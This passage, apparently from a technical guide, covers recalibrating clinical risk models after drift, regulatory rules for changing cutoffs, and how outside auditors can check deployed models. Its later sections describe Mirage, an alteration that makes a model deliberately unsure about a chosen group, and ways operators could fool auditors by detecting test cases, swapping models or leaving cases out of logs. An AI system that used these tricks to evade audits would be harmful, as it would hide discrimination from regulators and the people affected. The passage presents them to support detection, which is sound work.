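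$$\text{logit}(c)=\frac{\text{logit}(t)-a}{b}$$

The correction makes more work for reviewers. Suppose that a cutoff of 2% clears 2% of sick patients and 60% of healthy ones, as in the earlier example, and that a cutoff of 0.9% clears 0.8% and 50%. For every 10,000 patients, the results are:

| | Cases to review | Sick patients cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 10% prevalence, cutoff 2% | 4,580 | 20 |
| 20% prevalence, no correction | 5,160 | 40 |
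| 20% prevalence, either correction | 5,984 | 16 |

The correction adds 824 reviews and finds 24 more sick patients, or about 33 needless reviews for each useful one. A hospital that chose a 2% cutoff accepts up to 49, so the extra work is worthwhile by its own standard. Its staff may still be unable to do it. An organisation may also drop a stricter cutoff because of its side effects, as British police leaders did with one for face matching.

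Shifting the scores has some advantages over moving the cutoff. A doctor who looks at the score sees the right risk, and if several departments apply different cutoffs to the same score, one shift corrects them all. But a hospital often can't change the formula inside a commercial product, so it can only move the cutoff. If the product shows only a label, the hospital can't do that either.

In practice nobody knows the size of the shift in advance, so an analyst estimates it from recent labelled cases with a regression that holds the old log-odds fixed and fits only the intercept. When positives are rare, the standard error of this estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of their number, so with 100 positives the true odds could be about 20% higher or lower than the corrected ones. If the labelled cases don't include a random sample of those the system cleared, the correction will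 fit only flagged patients.

Zhang and colleagues had far fewer positives, only 16, when they corrected their Kawasaki disease model. An intercept shift brought the ratio of observed to expected cases from 0.054 to exactly 1.00, which was guaranteed because they fitted and checked the shift on the same children. With so few positives, the ratio's confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 2.00, so the corrected risks could still be wrong by a factor of two.

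### Changing the spread and shape of the scores

An intercept shift does not help if the scores are too extreme or too timid. Logistic recalibration, which David Cox proposed in 1958, also fits a slope:

$$\text{logit}(S')=a+b\,\text{logit}(S)$$

A slope $b$ below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle. The Kawasaki study had 16 positives, and its confidence interval for $b$ ran from 0.43 to 1.46. Because precision grows with the square root of the sample size, narrowing the interval to about ±0.2 would take roughly 100 positives.

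Machine-learning engineers use a near-identical method called Platt scaling, which fits the same kind of regression to a model's raw output. Temperature scaling is simpler. It divides all of a network's logits by one number $T$, which makes overconfident scores less extreme if $T$ is above 1. With two classes, this is equivalent to using a slope of $1/T$ and no intercept, so it cannot correct for a change in prevalence. A patient who scored 50% in the example above has a true risk of 69%, but temperature scaling leaves the score at 50% whatever $T$ is.

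Isotonic regression assumes nothing about the shape of the error except that a higher score never means a lower risk. Suppose four equal groups of patients, ordered by score, have observed rates of 1%, 3%, 2% and 8%. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and assigns both 2.5%. This flexibility requires a lot of data. Near a 2% cutoff, 500 labelled cases would contain about ten positives, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 3.7%.

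Mishra and colleagues propose fitting the usual recalibration intercept and slope, but giving more weight to cases whose observed risk is close to the cutoff. They do this because they prove that if a score ranks patients correctly by risk and is already calibrated at the cutoff, no recalibration can improve the decisions made there. They tested the method on an American heart-risk score that doctors use to recommend statins to people with a risk above 7.5%. In part of a multi-ethnic cohort, it gave a higher estimated net benefit than existing methods. However, its estimates are less precise, because giving less weight to cases far from the cutoff reduces the effective sample size.

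Shifting a model's intercept, the simplest correction, may be nearly enough to restore calibration. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* recalibrated a model for COVID-19 patients whenever the average gap between the model's scores and a smoothed calibration curve exceeded three percentage points. All the updating methods tested reduced the gap by about ten points compared with never updating, and shifting the intercept alone worked almost as well as also adjusting the slope.

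### Retraining the model or suspending automatic clearing

According to *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models*, logistic recalibration leaves discrimination unchanged because it keeps patients in the same order. If a new scanner has disrupted that order, recalibration cannot repair it. *Learning from drops*, a review of AI in cancer blood tests, recommends light corrections when the ranking is still accurate, and re-estimating the model when the relationship between inputs and outcome has changed.

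Retraining a regression with ten inputs means estimating eleven numbers, while retraining an image network can take thousands of labelled scans, as it did for Stanford's monitoring networks. Retraining the network can also change individual scores in ways that no formula describes, so the hospital has to retest its cutoff.

Suspending automatic clearing requires no labelled data, so it is the only correction available on the day an alarm sounds. In the example above, it would raise the number of reviews from 5,160 to 10,000. The extra reviews also supply labels for cases that the system would have cleared, which the hospital needs to find the cause and fit a correction. But a hospital that cut its reading staff when it bought the software may have nobody to do the extra reviews.

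### Choosing the smallest adequate update

A more complex update always fits the recent cases at least as well as a simpler one, even when the difference is noise. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, offer a way to choose among keeping a regression model, shifting its intercept, adjusting intercept and slope, and re-estimating every coefficient. The procedure uses likelihood ratio tests, which check whether a complex model fits better than its extra parameters would by chance:

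1. The analyst chooses a significance level, such as 5%, and tests the fully re-estimated model against the original. If it is not significantly better, the original stays.
2. Otherwise the analyst tests it against the original with a shifted intercept. If it is not significantly better, the intercept shift is enough.
3. Otherwise the analyst tests it against the version with a new intercept and slope. If it is significantly better than this too, the analyst adopts the fully re-estimated model, and if not, the recalibrated one.

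Because the model is updated only if the first test succeeds, the chance of changing a model that needs no change stays near 5%, or slightly above with small samples.

Vergouwe and colleagues tried this procedure on a model that predicts which prostate cancers are harmless. The model was developed on hospital patients, 20% of whom had harmless cancers, and they applied it to 278 men from a screening programme, 49% of whom did. The calibration slope was 1.01, but the intercept was 2.58, so the predictions were far too low. The procedure selected an intercept shift. Re-estimating all the coefficients would have made the model overconfident, with an optimism-corrected slope of 0.86 on new patients, or 0.76 if they had used only the first 100 men.

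A model of death after brain injury shows why a change in prevalence alone is a poor guide. Mortality was 24% in the original data and 34% in the new data, so a hospital applying the prevalence formula would have raised every patient's predicted odds of death by more than half. But the calibration intercept was almost zero, because the model already accounted for the new patients' worse condition. The calibration slope was 1.25, and with 822 patients the procedure selected re-estimation of the whole model.

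The procedure can also keep a faulty model when there is too little data. In a third example, a model of serious infections in feverish children, the procedure favoured re-estimation on the full sample of 2,019 children but kept the original model in 65% of the small samples drawn from it. A hospital that relies on the scores to clear patients shouldn't treat such a small-sample result as approval of the model. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* extends the procedure to models with more than two outcomes.

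### What goes wrong with frequent updates

Frequent updates let an organisation react sooner, but each update has fewer new cases to draw on. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) used data on 10,948 American lung transplants from 2010 to 2015. The model predicted death within a year, and each quarter supplied about 456 patients and 60 deaths. The researchers updated the model on one quarter's data and tested it on the next quarter's.

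| Strategy, applied every quarter | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Shift the intercept | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Adjust intercept and slope | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Closed testing | 0.575 | 0.12 |
| Re-estimate the model | 0.570 | 0.02 |

Re-estimating the model required fitting 15 parameters to about 60 deaths, and the resulting predictions were so extreme that their spread was almost entirely noise. Closed testing chose re-estimation five times in 24 quarters, often enough to make its overall results poor. Basing each update on the latest eight quarters instead of the latest one raised the calibration slope to 0.76 for re-estimation and to 0.92 for adjusting the intercept and slope.

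Schnellinger and colleagues conclude that more frequent updates work better. Their updates used each patient's outcome after a year to improve predictions for patients in the following quarter. Results would be less favourable in live use, because a hospital would have to wait a year for those outcomes. Repeated tests also cause needless updates, just as they cause false alarms in monitoring. At a 5% level, 24 quarterly tests have about a 70% chance of causing at least one needless update.

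Developers can also update a system using outcomes that the system itself has altered. In the earlier hospital ward example, recalibration lowered the patients' scores from 30% to 15%, and the ward stopped treating them early. Without early treatment, complications return to 30%. If the developer recalibrates every year, the next recalibration raises the scores again and treatment resumes. Every second year, 150 of the 1,000 patients have complications that treatment would have prevented. Mishra and colleagues avoid this by requiring outcomes from people who did not receive the intervention, but a hospital already using the model may not have them.

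### Updating after every case

Online recalibration slightly adjusts the intercept and slope after each new outcome, so a model can follow gradual change without anyone deciding when to update it. Jenkins and colleagues point out that such a model is hard to check because each version can be tested on only one new case before the model changes again. They propose validating the updating system as a whole instead. They also note that two patients with identical records could get different risk estimates on different days.

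Adaptive conformal methods, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, drop the assumption that future cases resemble past ones. A version for the miss rate would adjust the cutoff after each positive case:

$$c_{\text{new}}=c_{\text{old}}-\gamma\,(m-\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\gamma$ sets the step size, and $m$ is 1 if the system cleared the case and 0 if it flagged it. With a target of 1% and $\gamma=0.002$, each miss lowers the cutoff by almost 0.2 percentage points, and 99 correctly flagged positives raise it by the same amount. The cutoff can't fall much below zero, because at zero the system clears nobody and so misses no positives. If the cutoff starts at 2%, the system can therefore miss at most 21 of the first 1,000 positives, however the population changes. Over a longer run, the average miss rate approaches 1%.

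This guarantee needs a label for every positive case, including the cleared ones. If the hospital learns only about the positives it reviews, the method never records a miss and keeps raising the cutoff, from 2% to 4% after 1,000 flagged positives. As the cutoff rises, the system would clear more and more sick patients.

### Correcting the scores for each group

The 2,000 patients described earlier all score 4%, but half are from a group with a true risk of 1% and half from a group with a true risk of 7%. One intercept shift can't correct both groups, so each needs its own. Subtracting 1.42 from the log-odds of the first group and adding 0.59 to those of the second gives every patient a score that matches their group's true risk. At a cutoff of 5%, the hospital would then review the second group, which has 70 positives, and clear the first, which has 10.

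*Effect of model updating strategies on the performance* tested this kind of correction on diabetes models in a mixed-ancestry population in South Africa, where the original models were poorly calibrated. Adjusting the intercept, or the intercept and slope, improved calibration in every model, and the improvement largely persisted in validation.

A correction fitted to a small group can be unreliable. In the London mammography study, a shift fitted to the 21 cancers among women of mixed ethnicity could leave the odds wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, which may be worse than the error it was meant to fix. A common compromise is to move a small group's correction part of the way towards the overall correction, and to move it further when the group has fewer positives.

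Separate shifts work when each patient belongs to one group. The multicalibration algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues handles groups that overlap:

1. The analyst lists the groups and sets a tolerance, such as one percentage point.
2. For each group and each score, the analyst compares the score with the observed share of positives.
3. If a gap exceeds the tolerance, the analyst moves the scores of those patients by the size of the gap.
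4. The analyst repeats the comparison with the new scores until no gap exceeds the tolerance.

The process ends because each adjustment lowers the average squared error, which cannot fall below zero.

In the earlier example, every patient scores 4%, but the true risk is 7% for older women and younger men and 1% for younger women and older men. The list of groups to check contains women, men, older people, younger people and older women. Only older women show a gap between score and true risk, so the first adjustment raises their score to 7%. The women who still score 4% are now all young, which reveals their gap, and their score drops to 1%. In the same way, the score for older men then drops to 1% and the score for younger men rises to 7%. Listing one combination of age and sex was enough to correct all four.

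In real data, some gaps are due to chance. If 500 patients have a true risk of 4%, the observed share will differ from 4% by more than one percentage point about a quarter of the time. The analyst therefore needs a generous tolerance or large groups, and separate data to confirm the result. The algorithm also changes how patients are ranked by predicted risk, which Mishra and colleagues regard as a fundamental change to a model rather than a recalibration in the strict sense.

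A hospital can get the same decisions by giving each group its own cutoff on the original score. In the two-group example, the cutoffs would be about 18% for the first group and 2.8% for the second. If one person from each group scores 10%, the system clears the first, whose true risk is 2.6%, and sends the second, whose true risk is 17%, to review. Separate cutoffs can be defended against a charge of discrimination because a single cutoff would treat people with the same true risk differently. This defence does not cover cutoffs that equalise miss rates between groups whose scores are already calibrated.

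Even where the defence holds, it may not be legally sufficient. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cutoffs on job-related tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. That rule doesn't apply to medical tests, but general discrimination law does. European data protection law gives data on ethnicity special protection, so a hospital may not have the data it needs to fit the correction.

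Corrections based on ethnicity also face a medical objection. Ethnic categories are crude, and a correction can stay in use after the reason for it has gone. American kidney specialists abandoned a race adjustment in a standard measure of kidney function in 2021, partly because it could delay care for Black patients. A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by correcting for the cause instead. Nobody objects to separate cutoffs for two makes of mammography machine, though in the Swiss screening study these were not enough for the Philips images.

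### Getting permission to change a cutoff

Correcting a cutoff or calibration changes a product that a regulator may have already authorised. In the United States, a significant change to a medical device normally requires a new application to the FDA. Since 2022, the law has let a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued in August 2025) sets out what such a plan should contain for AI.

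The first part of the plan lists the specific changes and states whether people or software will make them and whether they will apply at every site or differ between sites. The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against criteria fixed in advance and inform users. The third part assesses the benefits and risks. The guidance favours a small number of changes that the manufacturer can test, and suggests firm limits on automatic changes.

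A hypothetical plan for the model in the first example might allow the manufacturer to shift the intercept by up to 1 in either direction at any one hospital. It could require at least 100 recent positives, including some from a random sample of cleared cases, and a test on separate patients before the change goes live. The plan would allow a shift of 0.81 if it passed the test, but not a shift of 1.2. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, FDA would generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, legal terms for products that nobody may put on the market, and could seize it or seek an injunction.

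The guidance also asks manufacturers to describe their planned changes, test methods and performance requirements in public summaries, but lets them omit trade secrets. When a manufacturer later submits an application for another purpose, the FDA does not intend to re-examine changes already made under the plan. Once the agency has reviewed the procedure, the manufacturer judges whether each correction has passed.

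The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. A system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified and documented beforehand do not count as substantial. Anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so a hospital that adds its own recalibration formula to a product may become responsible for it. Medical devices must also comply with separate EU rules, under which certain changes need approval from the private body that certified the device.

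### Testing and recording each correction

Whoever makes a correction needs labelled cases that were not used to fit it in order to test it, just as a developer does when first choosing a cutoff. A small hospital may not have enough. If it has 100 recent positives and fits the correction to half of them, the other 50 are too few to rule out a miss rate of 5%.

Each correction also needs a dated record of the model version, the recalibration formula, the cutoff, the data behind them and the test result. Without one, two parties can each correct the same error. For example, a hospital might raise its cutoff from 2% to 4.4% because prevalence has fallen from 20% to 10% and the scores are now too high. A few months later, the developer notices the same drift and lowers all the scores by 0.81 on the log-odds scale. This corrects the scores, but with the cutoff still at 4.4%, the system clears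 patients with a risk of up to 4.4%, more than twice the 2% the hospital meant to accept.

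## What an outside auditor must see, and how an audit can be misled

A dated record of model versions, cutoffs and corrections would also help an outside auditor, but the developer and the hospital hold that record and control who sees it. What an auditor can establish depends on how much they share.

### Five levels of access

| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
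|---|---|---|
| Final decisions only | How many cases the system clears, by month, site or group | The scores, the cutoff and the outcomes |
| Scores on the auditor's own labelled cases | Discrimination and calibration on those cases | Whether live cases resemble them |
| Live logs of scores, cutoffs and model versions | Shifts in the scores and changes to the cutoff | The outcomes |
| Live logs joined to labels | Miss rate and calibration in the live population, overall and by group | The outcomes of unlabelled cases, and any cases left out of the log |
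| The model as well | How changing an input changes the score, and how a new version scores old cases | The outcomes of future patients |

An auditor cannot detect miscalibration from decisions alone, because very different scores can lead to the same decisions. Suppose two systems with a 2% cutoff each clear the same 9,000 patients and flag the same 1,000. The first gives the cleared patients a score of 1% and the flagged patients 30%, while the second gives them 0.01% and 99%. If 1% of the cleared patients and 30% of the flagged patients turn out to be ill, the first system is perfectly calibrated and the second is far off.

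If the auditor also had labels for the decisions, they could calculate the miss rate, which is 90 out of 390, or 23%, for both systems. That may be enough to judge a fixed operating point. But the auditor still couldn't tell that doctors using the second system see "99%" for patients whose risk is 30%. Nor could they tell that lowering the cutoff to 0.5% would send every patient to review under the first system and change nothing under the second.

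An auditor who can submit labelled cases and see the scores can easily check calibration, but only for those cases. In the Swiss screening programme, an auditor who tested ProFound AI only on Siemens images would not have discovered how many cancers it missed on Philips images. Test collections also tend to have a much higher proportion of positive cases than a clinic sees. If half of the auditor's cases are positive, compared with 2% of the clinic's, the odds of disease at every score are 49 times as high in the test. About half of the test cases that score 2% will then be positive, even if 2% is exactly right for the clinic's patients.

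Live logs record the cases the system actually handles, which removes the doubt about whether test cases resemble them, but most labels for cleared cases still have to come from random review. For judging a cutoff in live use, logs joined to labels are more useful than the model itself. An auditor with a complete copy of the software could find out that it reacts to the make of scanner, but without labels could not tell how many of last month's cleared patients had cancer.

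### How many labelled cases an audit needs

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) works out how many pairs of scores and outcomes are needed to judge calibration. It measures miscalibration by the calibration decision loss, which is the largest average gain, across all decision problems with limited stakes, that someone could get by converting the scores to other numbers before acting on them. This loss is zero when the scores are perfectly calibrated and positive otherwise.

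The paper distinguishes two tasks, for which it uses the words "testing" and "auditing" in a narrow sense. In both, the checker must reject a system whose decision loss is above a limit $\alpha$, and must be right at least two-thirds of the time. They differ in which systems the checker must accept:

- In testing, the checker must accept every system whose decision loss is at most $\beta$, a lower limit.
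- In auditing, the checker must accept only systems whose expected calibration error is at most $\beta/2$, which is a stricter condition.

Suppose a system's scores fall into 1,000 equally common narrow bands, and the true risk alternates from band to band between ten percentage points above the score and ten below it. The expected calibration error across bands is 0.10. But if the hospital considers only conversions that keep the scores in order, it can gain at most 0.0002, because the errors in neighbouring bands cancel. A tester with a $\beta$ of 0.01 must pass this system, while an auditor in the paper's sense is allowed to fail it. Auditing is easier than testing because an auditor must give the right verdict on fewer systems.

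If a check is guaranteed to be right only two-thirds of the time, a bad system can pass it up to a third of the time. A company allowed to try three times with fresh cases and report only its best result would then have up to a 70% chance of getting a bad system through. The auditor can prevent this by counting every attempt, or by repeating the check and using the majority result.

The number of cases needed depends on the required precision $\varepsilon$, the distance between the two limits, and on how varied the conversions are. Each conversion, combined with a cutoff, gives a rule that sorts scores into "review" and "clear". The variety of these rules is measured by their VC dimension $d$, the largest number of different scores that the rules can sort in every possible way. Testing then needs at most on the order of

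$$\frac{d\,\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

labelled cases. Auditing needs at least on the order of $\sqrt d$, however lax the precision. If the conversions keep the scores in order, every rule is a single cutoff and $d$ is 1. If a rule may send up to $r$ separate bands of scores to review, the number of cases grows in proportion to $r$.

The formula omits a constant, so it gives only relative sample sizes. If 5,000 labelled cases were enough for a precision of 0.02, a precision of 0.01 would take about 24,000. Allowing three separate bands instead of one would triple the number of cases needed.

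A precision of 0.01 is loose for a rare disease. With a cutoff of 2%, the paper's scale assigns a loss of 1.96 to a missed patient and 0.04 to a needless review, the same ratio of 49 to 1 as before. A decision loss of 0.01 per patient then corresponds to at least 51 avoidable misses among 10,000 patients. If 200 of them are ill, that is a quarter of the ill patients. Reducing this to two misses would require a precision of about 0.0004 and, by the formula, over 1,000 times as many cases. The formula has to cover all cutoffs and all stakes, so a hospital checking only the miss rate at one fixed cutoff needs far fewer cases, such as the 299 positive ones in the earlier calculation.

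Gopalan and colleagues explain that an auditor cannot measure expected calibration error from any finite sample without grouping the scores into bins. Suppose a system uses a million different scores, all equally common. If it is perfectly calibrated, 40% of the patients who score exactly 0.400000 are ill, and the same holds for every other score. Now suppose instead that the patients who share a score are either all ill or all healthy, as decided by a past coin toss weighted by that score. The system is then badly miscalibrated, but the auditor cannot tell the two cases apart until two patients in the sample have exactly the same score. An even chance of a single repeat requires almost 1,200 patients, and that number grows without limit as the scores gain decimal places. Grouping the scores into bins avoids this problem, but it gives a coarser measure of calibration.

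The paper proves that no finite number of cases is enough to audit the decision loss, even if the conversions are restricted to smooth ones, in which the result changes by no more than the score does. An auditor should instead agree in advance on a simple kind of decision rule, such as a single cutoff.

### Scores for several diseases at once

Many systems report a probability for each of several diagnoses. The strictest form of calibration requires that patients with the same list of probabilities have those diagnoses at exactly those rates. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024) proves that the number of cases needed to check this grows exponentially with the number of diagnoses. If a system rounds every probability to the nearest 10%, there are 11 possible lists for two diagnoses, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten, so the auditor can't expect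 to see many patients with the same list.

Checking each class by itself takes far fewer cases, but it can miss errors that matter. In the following invented example, a system gives separate scores for two skin cancers, melanoma and carcinoma, and the four groups of patients are the same size.

| Group | Melanoma score | Melanoma rate | Carcinoma score | Carcinoma rate | Total score | Total rate |
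|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| 2 | 1% | 0% | 3% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| 3 | 3% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| 4 | 3% | 4% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 8% |

Exactly 1% of patients with a melanoma score of 1% have melanoma, as do 3% of those with a score of 3%. The carcinoma scores are equally well calibrated. But a clinic that used these scores to review everyone with a total cancer risk above 3% would clear the first group, whose actual risk is 4%, and review the second and third groups, whose actual risk is 2%.

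The paper proposes a compromise called projected smooth calibration. It requires the summed probability of any combination of classes, such as "either cancer", to be close to a calibrated one. The number of cases the auditor needs no longer grows exponentially with the number of classes, but it rises steeply with the precision required. If the clinic uses only one combination, the auditor can add up the scores and check the total as if there were two classes, cancer and no cancer.

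### Letting the model owner do most of the work

Labels are often the most expensive part of an audit because a specialist has to judge each case. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, September 2026) shows how an auditor can leave most of the labeling to the model's owner without trusting the owner.

The owner makes a claim about an average, for example that the system is wrong in 5% of cases. The parties agree that the auditor should accept the claim if the true rate is within one percentage point of it and reject it if the true rate is more than two points away. The difference between these two distances is the tolerance gap $g$, here one point, or 0.01. Leaving out constant factors, the owner evaluates $1/g^2$ cases, or 10,000, and the auditor evaluates $1/g$, or 100. The simplest version works like this:

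1. The owner fixes the model.
2. The auditor draws 10,000 new cases and sends them to the owner.
3. The owner runs the model on all of them, has a specialist judge each answer and returns the results.
4. The auditor checks that the average of the results fits the claim, then picks 100 cases at random, evaluates them independently and compares.

To shift the average by one percentage point, the owner would have to falsify at least 100 of the 10,000 results. A random check of 100 cases finds at least one falsified result 63% of the time, and a check of 300 finds one 95% of the time. If each judgement takes five minutes, the owner spends about 830 hours judging all 10,000 cases, and the auditor spends 25 hours checking 300. The paper proves that the auditor needs at least about $1/g$ evaluations, and that the two parties together need at least about $1/g^2$.

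The auditor needs fewer evaluations but must still collect all 10,000 patient cases if they come from a real population, and the paper proves that no exchange with the owner can reduce this number. Artificial cases from a public generator avoid the need for collection. A lottery draw held after the owner has fixed the model can select these cases, so that neither side can choose favourable ones. The owner then evaluates the model on them once, and any number of auditors can check the results.

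However, a result on artificial cases holds for real patients only if the two populations are alike. Suppose the probability of any event differs by at most one percentage point between them. The overall error rate can then also differ by up to one point. But for a group that makes up 5% of the artificial cases, the bound in the paper allows the error rate to differ by up to 50 points, so the result would provide almost no information about that group.

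The method also works for calibration but needs more evaluations. To check a band of scores, the parties test whether the share of patients who are both in the band and ill matches what the scores imply. If the band contains 2% of patients, estimating its illness rate to within one percentage point requires estimating the averages over all patients to within 0.02 percentage points. With $g$ at 0.0002, the auditor needs about 5,000 evaluations and the owner about 25 million. Miss rates have the same problem when the disease is rare. The auditor can avoid it by drawing cases directly from the band or, for miss rates, from a registry of confirmed cancers.

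The owner's specialists and the auditor's may also disagree in good faith. Couteau and colleagues show that the method still saves work if the gap $g$ is more than twice the average disagreement. If two radiologists differ on 3% of images, $g$ must exceed six percentage points, which is too coarse for checking a miss rate of 1%. The paper provides proofs and a framework, not a ready-made auditing tool, and it assumes that the owner does not change the model after learning the audit cases.

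### Making the system unsure about chosen people

Most of the cutoffs in earlier sections send risky cases to human review to protect the people involved, but review can be a burden for a loan applicant. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a dishonest lender that wants to avoid a certain group without openly rejecting its members. The lender alters its model to be less confident about them, so the system labels them "uncertain". They then face extra paperwork and delays until many give up. The regulator sees few rejections, and the lender can say it was being careful.

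The researchers built models of this kind and called the method Mirage. The altered models still gave the right answer about as often as before, even for the targeted people, so checking accuracy did not reveal the alteration. They also proved that such an alteration is always possible in an ordinary neural network. It is therefore not enough for a company to prove that it ran its model correctly, because the fault may be in the model itself.

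A calibration check can reveal the alteration. If a model is right 94% of the time about a group but reports 60% confidence, an auditor with labelled cases and the model's real scores would notice that the scores for that group are too low. But the company may refuse to hand over the model, and if it supplies only the scores, it can make them up.

### How Confidential Guardian works

The defence that Rabanser and colleagues propose relies on a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. Here the hidden data is the model, and the statement is that its calibration error on a set of reference cases is below a limit. The procedure has these steps:

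1. The auditor supplies labelled reference cases and sets the limit and the number of confidence bins.
2. The company commits to its model. A cryptographic commitment resembles a sealed envelope: the auditor can't see inside, and the company can't swap the contents.
3. The company runs the model on every reference case and proves that each score came from the committed model.
4. It proves which bin each score belongs to. For each bin it keeps hidden totals of the cases, the confidence and the correct answers.
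5. It proves that average confidence and accuracy differ by less than the limit in every bin. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

The company should commit to the model before it sees the reference cases, because otherwise it could adjust the model to pass the audit on those cases alone.

The researchers tested the idea on five datasets. One was artificial, and these are the results for the other four:

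| Task | Targeted group | Share of cases | ECE before | ECE after | Gap in the affected bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photographs | Willow trees | 1.0% | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.585 |
| Estimating age from a face | White men | 22.9% | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.329 |
| Predicting loan repayment | Under 35, low credit score, home improvement loan | 2.2% | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.114 |
| Predicting income | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.092 |

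Accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in every test. The gap in the affected bin was much larger than the overall ECE, so the procedure checks every bin. The paper suggests an auditor might allow an ECE of 0.01 to 0.03. If the only test were an ECE limit of 0.03, both altered models in the last two rows would pass and the unaltered image models would fail.

The willow result may make detection look easier than it is. Willows were only 1% of the images, so changing their scores could raise the ECE by at most about 0.02. It rose by 0.116, so most of the increase came from other images whose scores the alteration had also disturbed. A more careful operator might raise the ECE less. The researchers also tried weaker alterations, which were harder to detect but less useful to the operator because the targeted people's scores overlapped more with everyone else's.

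A strict limit for every bin can also cause a well-calibrated model to fail by chance. If a bin contains 20 cases and the model is right 80% of the time, the observed accuracy will typically differ from 80% by about nine percentage points. A failed check doesn't prove bad intent, and Rabanser and colleagues treat it as a reason to investigate. Intent matters less to a hospital, which needs to know that the scores are wrong whatever the reason, and the same check would catch ordinary calibration drift.

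Larger models require more time and communication per proof. For the loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per reference case on a laptop, so 9,000 cases would take about an hour. For the face model, the researchers estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per case, so 1,000 images would take almost four days and more than a terabyte of communication.

The result also depends on whom the reference cases include. The alteration became much harder to detect as the researchers removed more of the targeted group from the reference data. An operator who knows that an auditor tests for sex and ethnicity could target people by occupation or district instead. Reference cases drawn at random from the people the system handles would include every group in proportion, but a group that makes up 2% of applicants would supply only about 20 of 1,000 cases.

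### Proving that the audited system is the live one

Confidential Guardian's proof covers only the model in the sealed envelope, and the company could use a different model for its customers. AI software could also handle test cases differently if they arrive through a special channel. In 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars in a similar way, to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it. An auditor can make test cases harder to recognize by working with the hospital to mix them into its ordinary work.

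A commitment can also tie the audit to live use. Before the audit, the company publishes a digital fingerprint of the model, its recalibration formula and the cutoff. This fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. During live use, the system logs each score with a fingerprint of the image. The auditor later picks logged cases at random, and the company must show that the committed model gives the logged score for the same image. If a different model handled 5% of the cases, a check of 60 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. The company can rerun the cases in front of the auditor or, to keep the model hidden, supply zero-knowledge proofs. The proofs would take about five and a half hours at the rate estimated for the face model.

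The log has to match what the doctor saw, so the auditor should compare some entries with the hospital's own records. The cutoff is easier to verify. If the committed cutoff is 2%, a single cleared case with a score above 2% is enough to show that something else determined the decision.

Couteau and colleagues state that any change to the model or the evaluation rule requires a new certificate. Vara's model changed three times during the German screening study, so under that rule a certificate for the software would have expired at the first change.

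### Incomplete logs, patient records and trade secrets

An operator can mislead an auditor without changing the model by leaving unfavorable cases out of the log. Suppose a cancer registry shows that 1,000 of the patients a system handled had cancer. The log contains only 980 of them, and the system cleared 10 of those, so the miss rate appears to be about 1%. If the system also cleared the 20 missing patients, the true rate is 3%.

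Each log entry can include a fingerprint of the one before it, so nobody can delete or change an old entry without breaking the chain. If the company also sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party every day, it can't rewrite the whole chain after learning how patients fared. Neither measure catches cases that were never logged, so the auditor also has to compare the log with a count the company doesn't control, such as the hospital's list of X-ray orders. If entries are missing, the auditor can report the miss rate under the worst-case assumption, which is 3% in this example, and leave the operator to explain the gap.

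Patient privacy is a separate obstacle, because the company usually has the scores and the hospital has the diagnoses, and the auditor must match them patient by patient. The auditor can do this inside the hospital's own secure system and take away only totals. Data holders often suppress small counts so that no one can identify a patient. That can remove the figures the auditor needs, such as three missed cancers among 50 cleared patients from one ethnic group. The auditor should do the subgroup checks before any suppression, and publish whether each group passed instead of the counts.

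Confidential Guardian also has a version in which the company supplies the reference cases and keeps them hidden. This protects the patients, but the auditor must trust the company to choose representative cases. The company would lose most of its discretion over that choice if a public lottery draw determined which cases were used from a log it had already committed to.

Companies may object that an audit would expose trade secrets. Most checks of a cutoff pose little risk of this, because the auditor needs only scores, cutoffs, version numbers and labels. When an audit must examine the model's internal workings, zero-knowledge proofs can keep them secret, at least for smaller models. Some products, such as hChestXR, withhold the scores, but a hospital can make access to every score a condition of buying the software.

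## Who has the duty to monitor and the right to audit

A hospital that did not secure access to the scores when it bought the software has to rely on the law to get it, as does anyone outside the hospital. The table compares the main rules that apply to deployed systems. A notified body is a private organisation that certifies medical devices in the EU under government supervision. The Digital Services Act is the EU's law on online platforms.

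| Rules | Who must monitor | Mention of cutoffs or calibration | Can an outsider demand data? | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | The manufacturer, mainly by reporting incidents | Cutoffs, in draft guidance only | No | Recall, or an order to study the device |
| EU device law | The manufacturer | None | No, but a notified body inspects the manufacturer | Loss of the certificate, withdrawal from sale |
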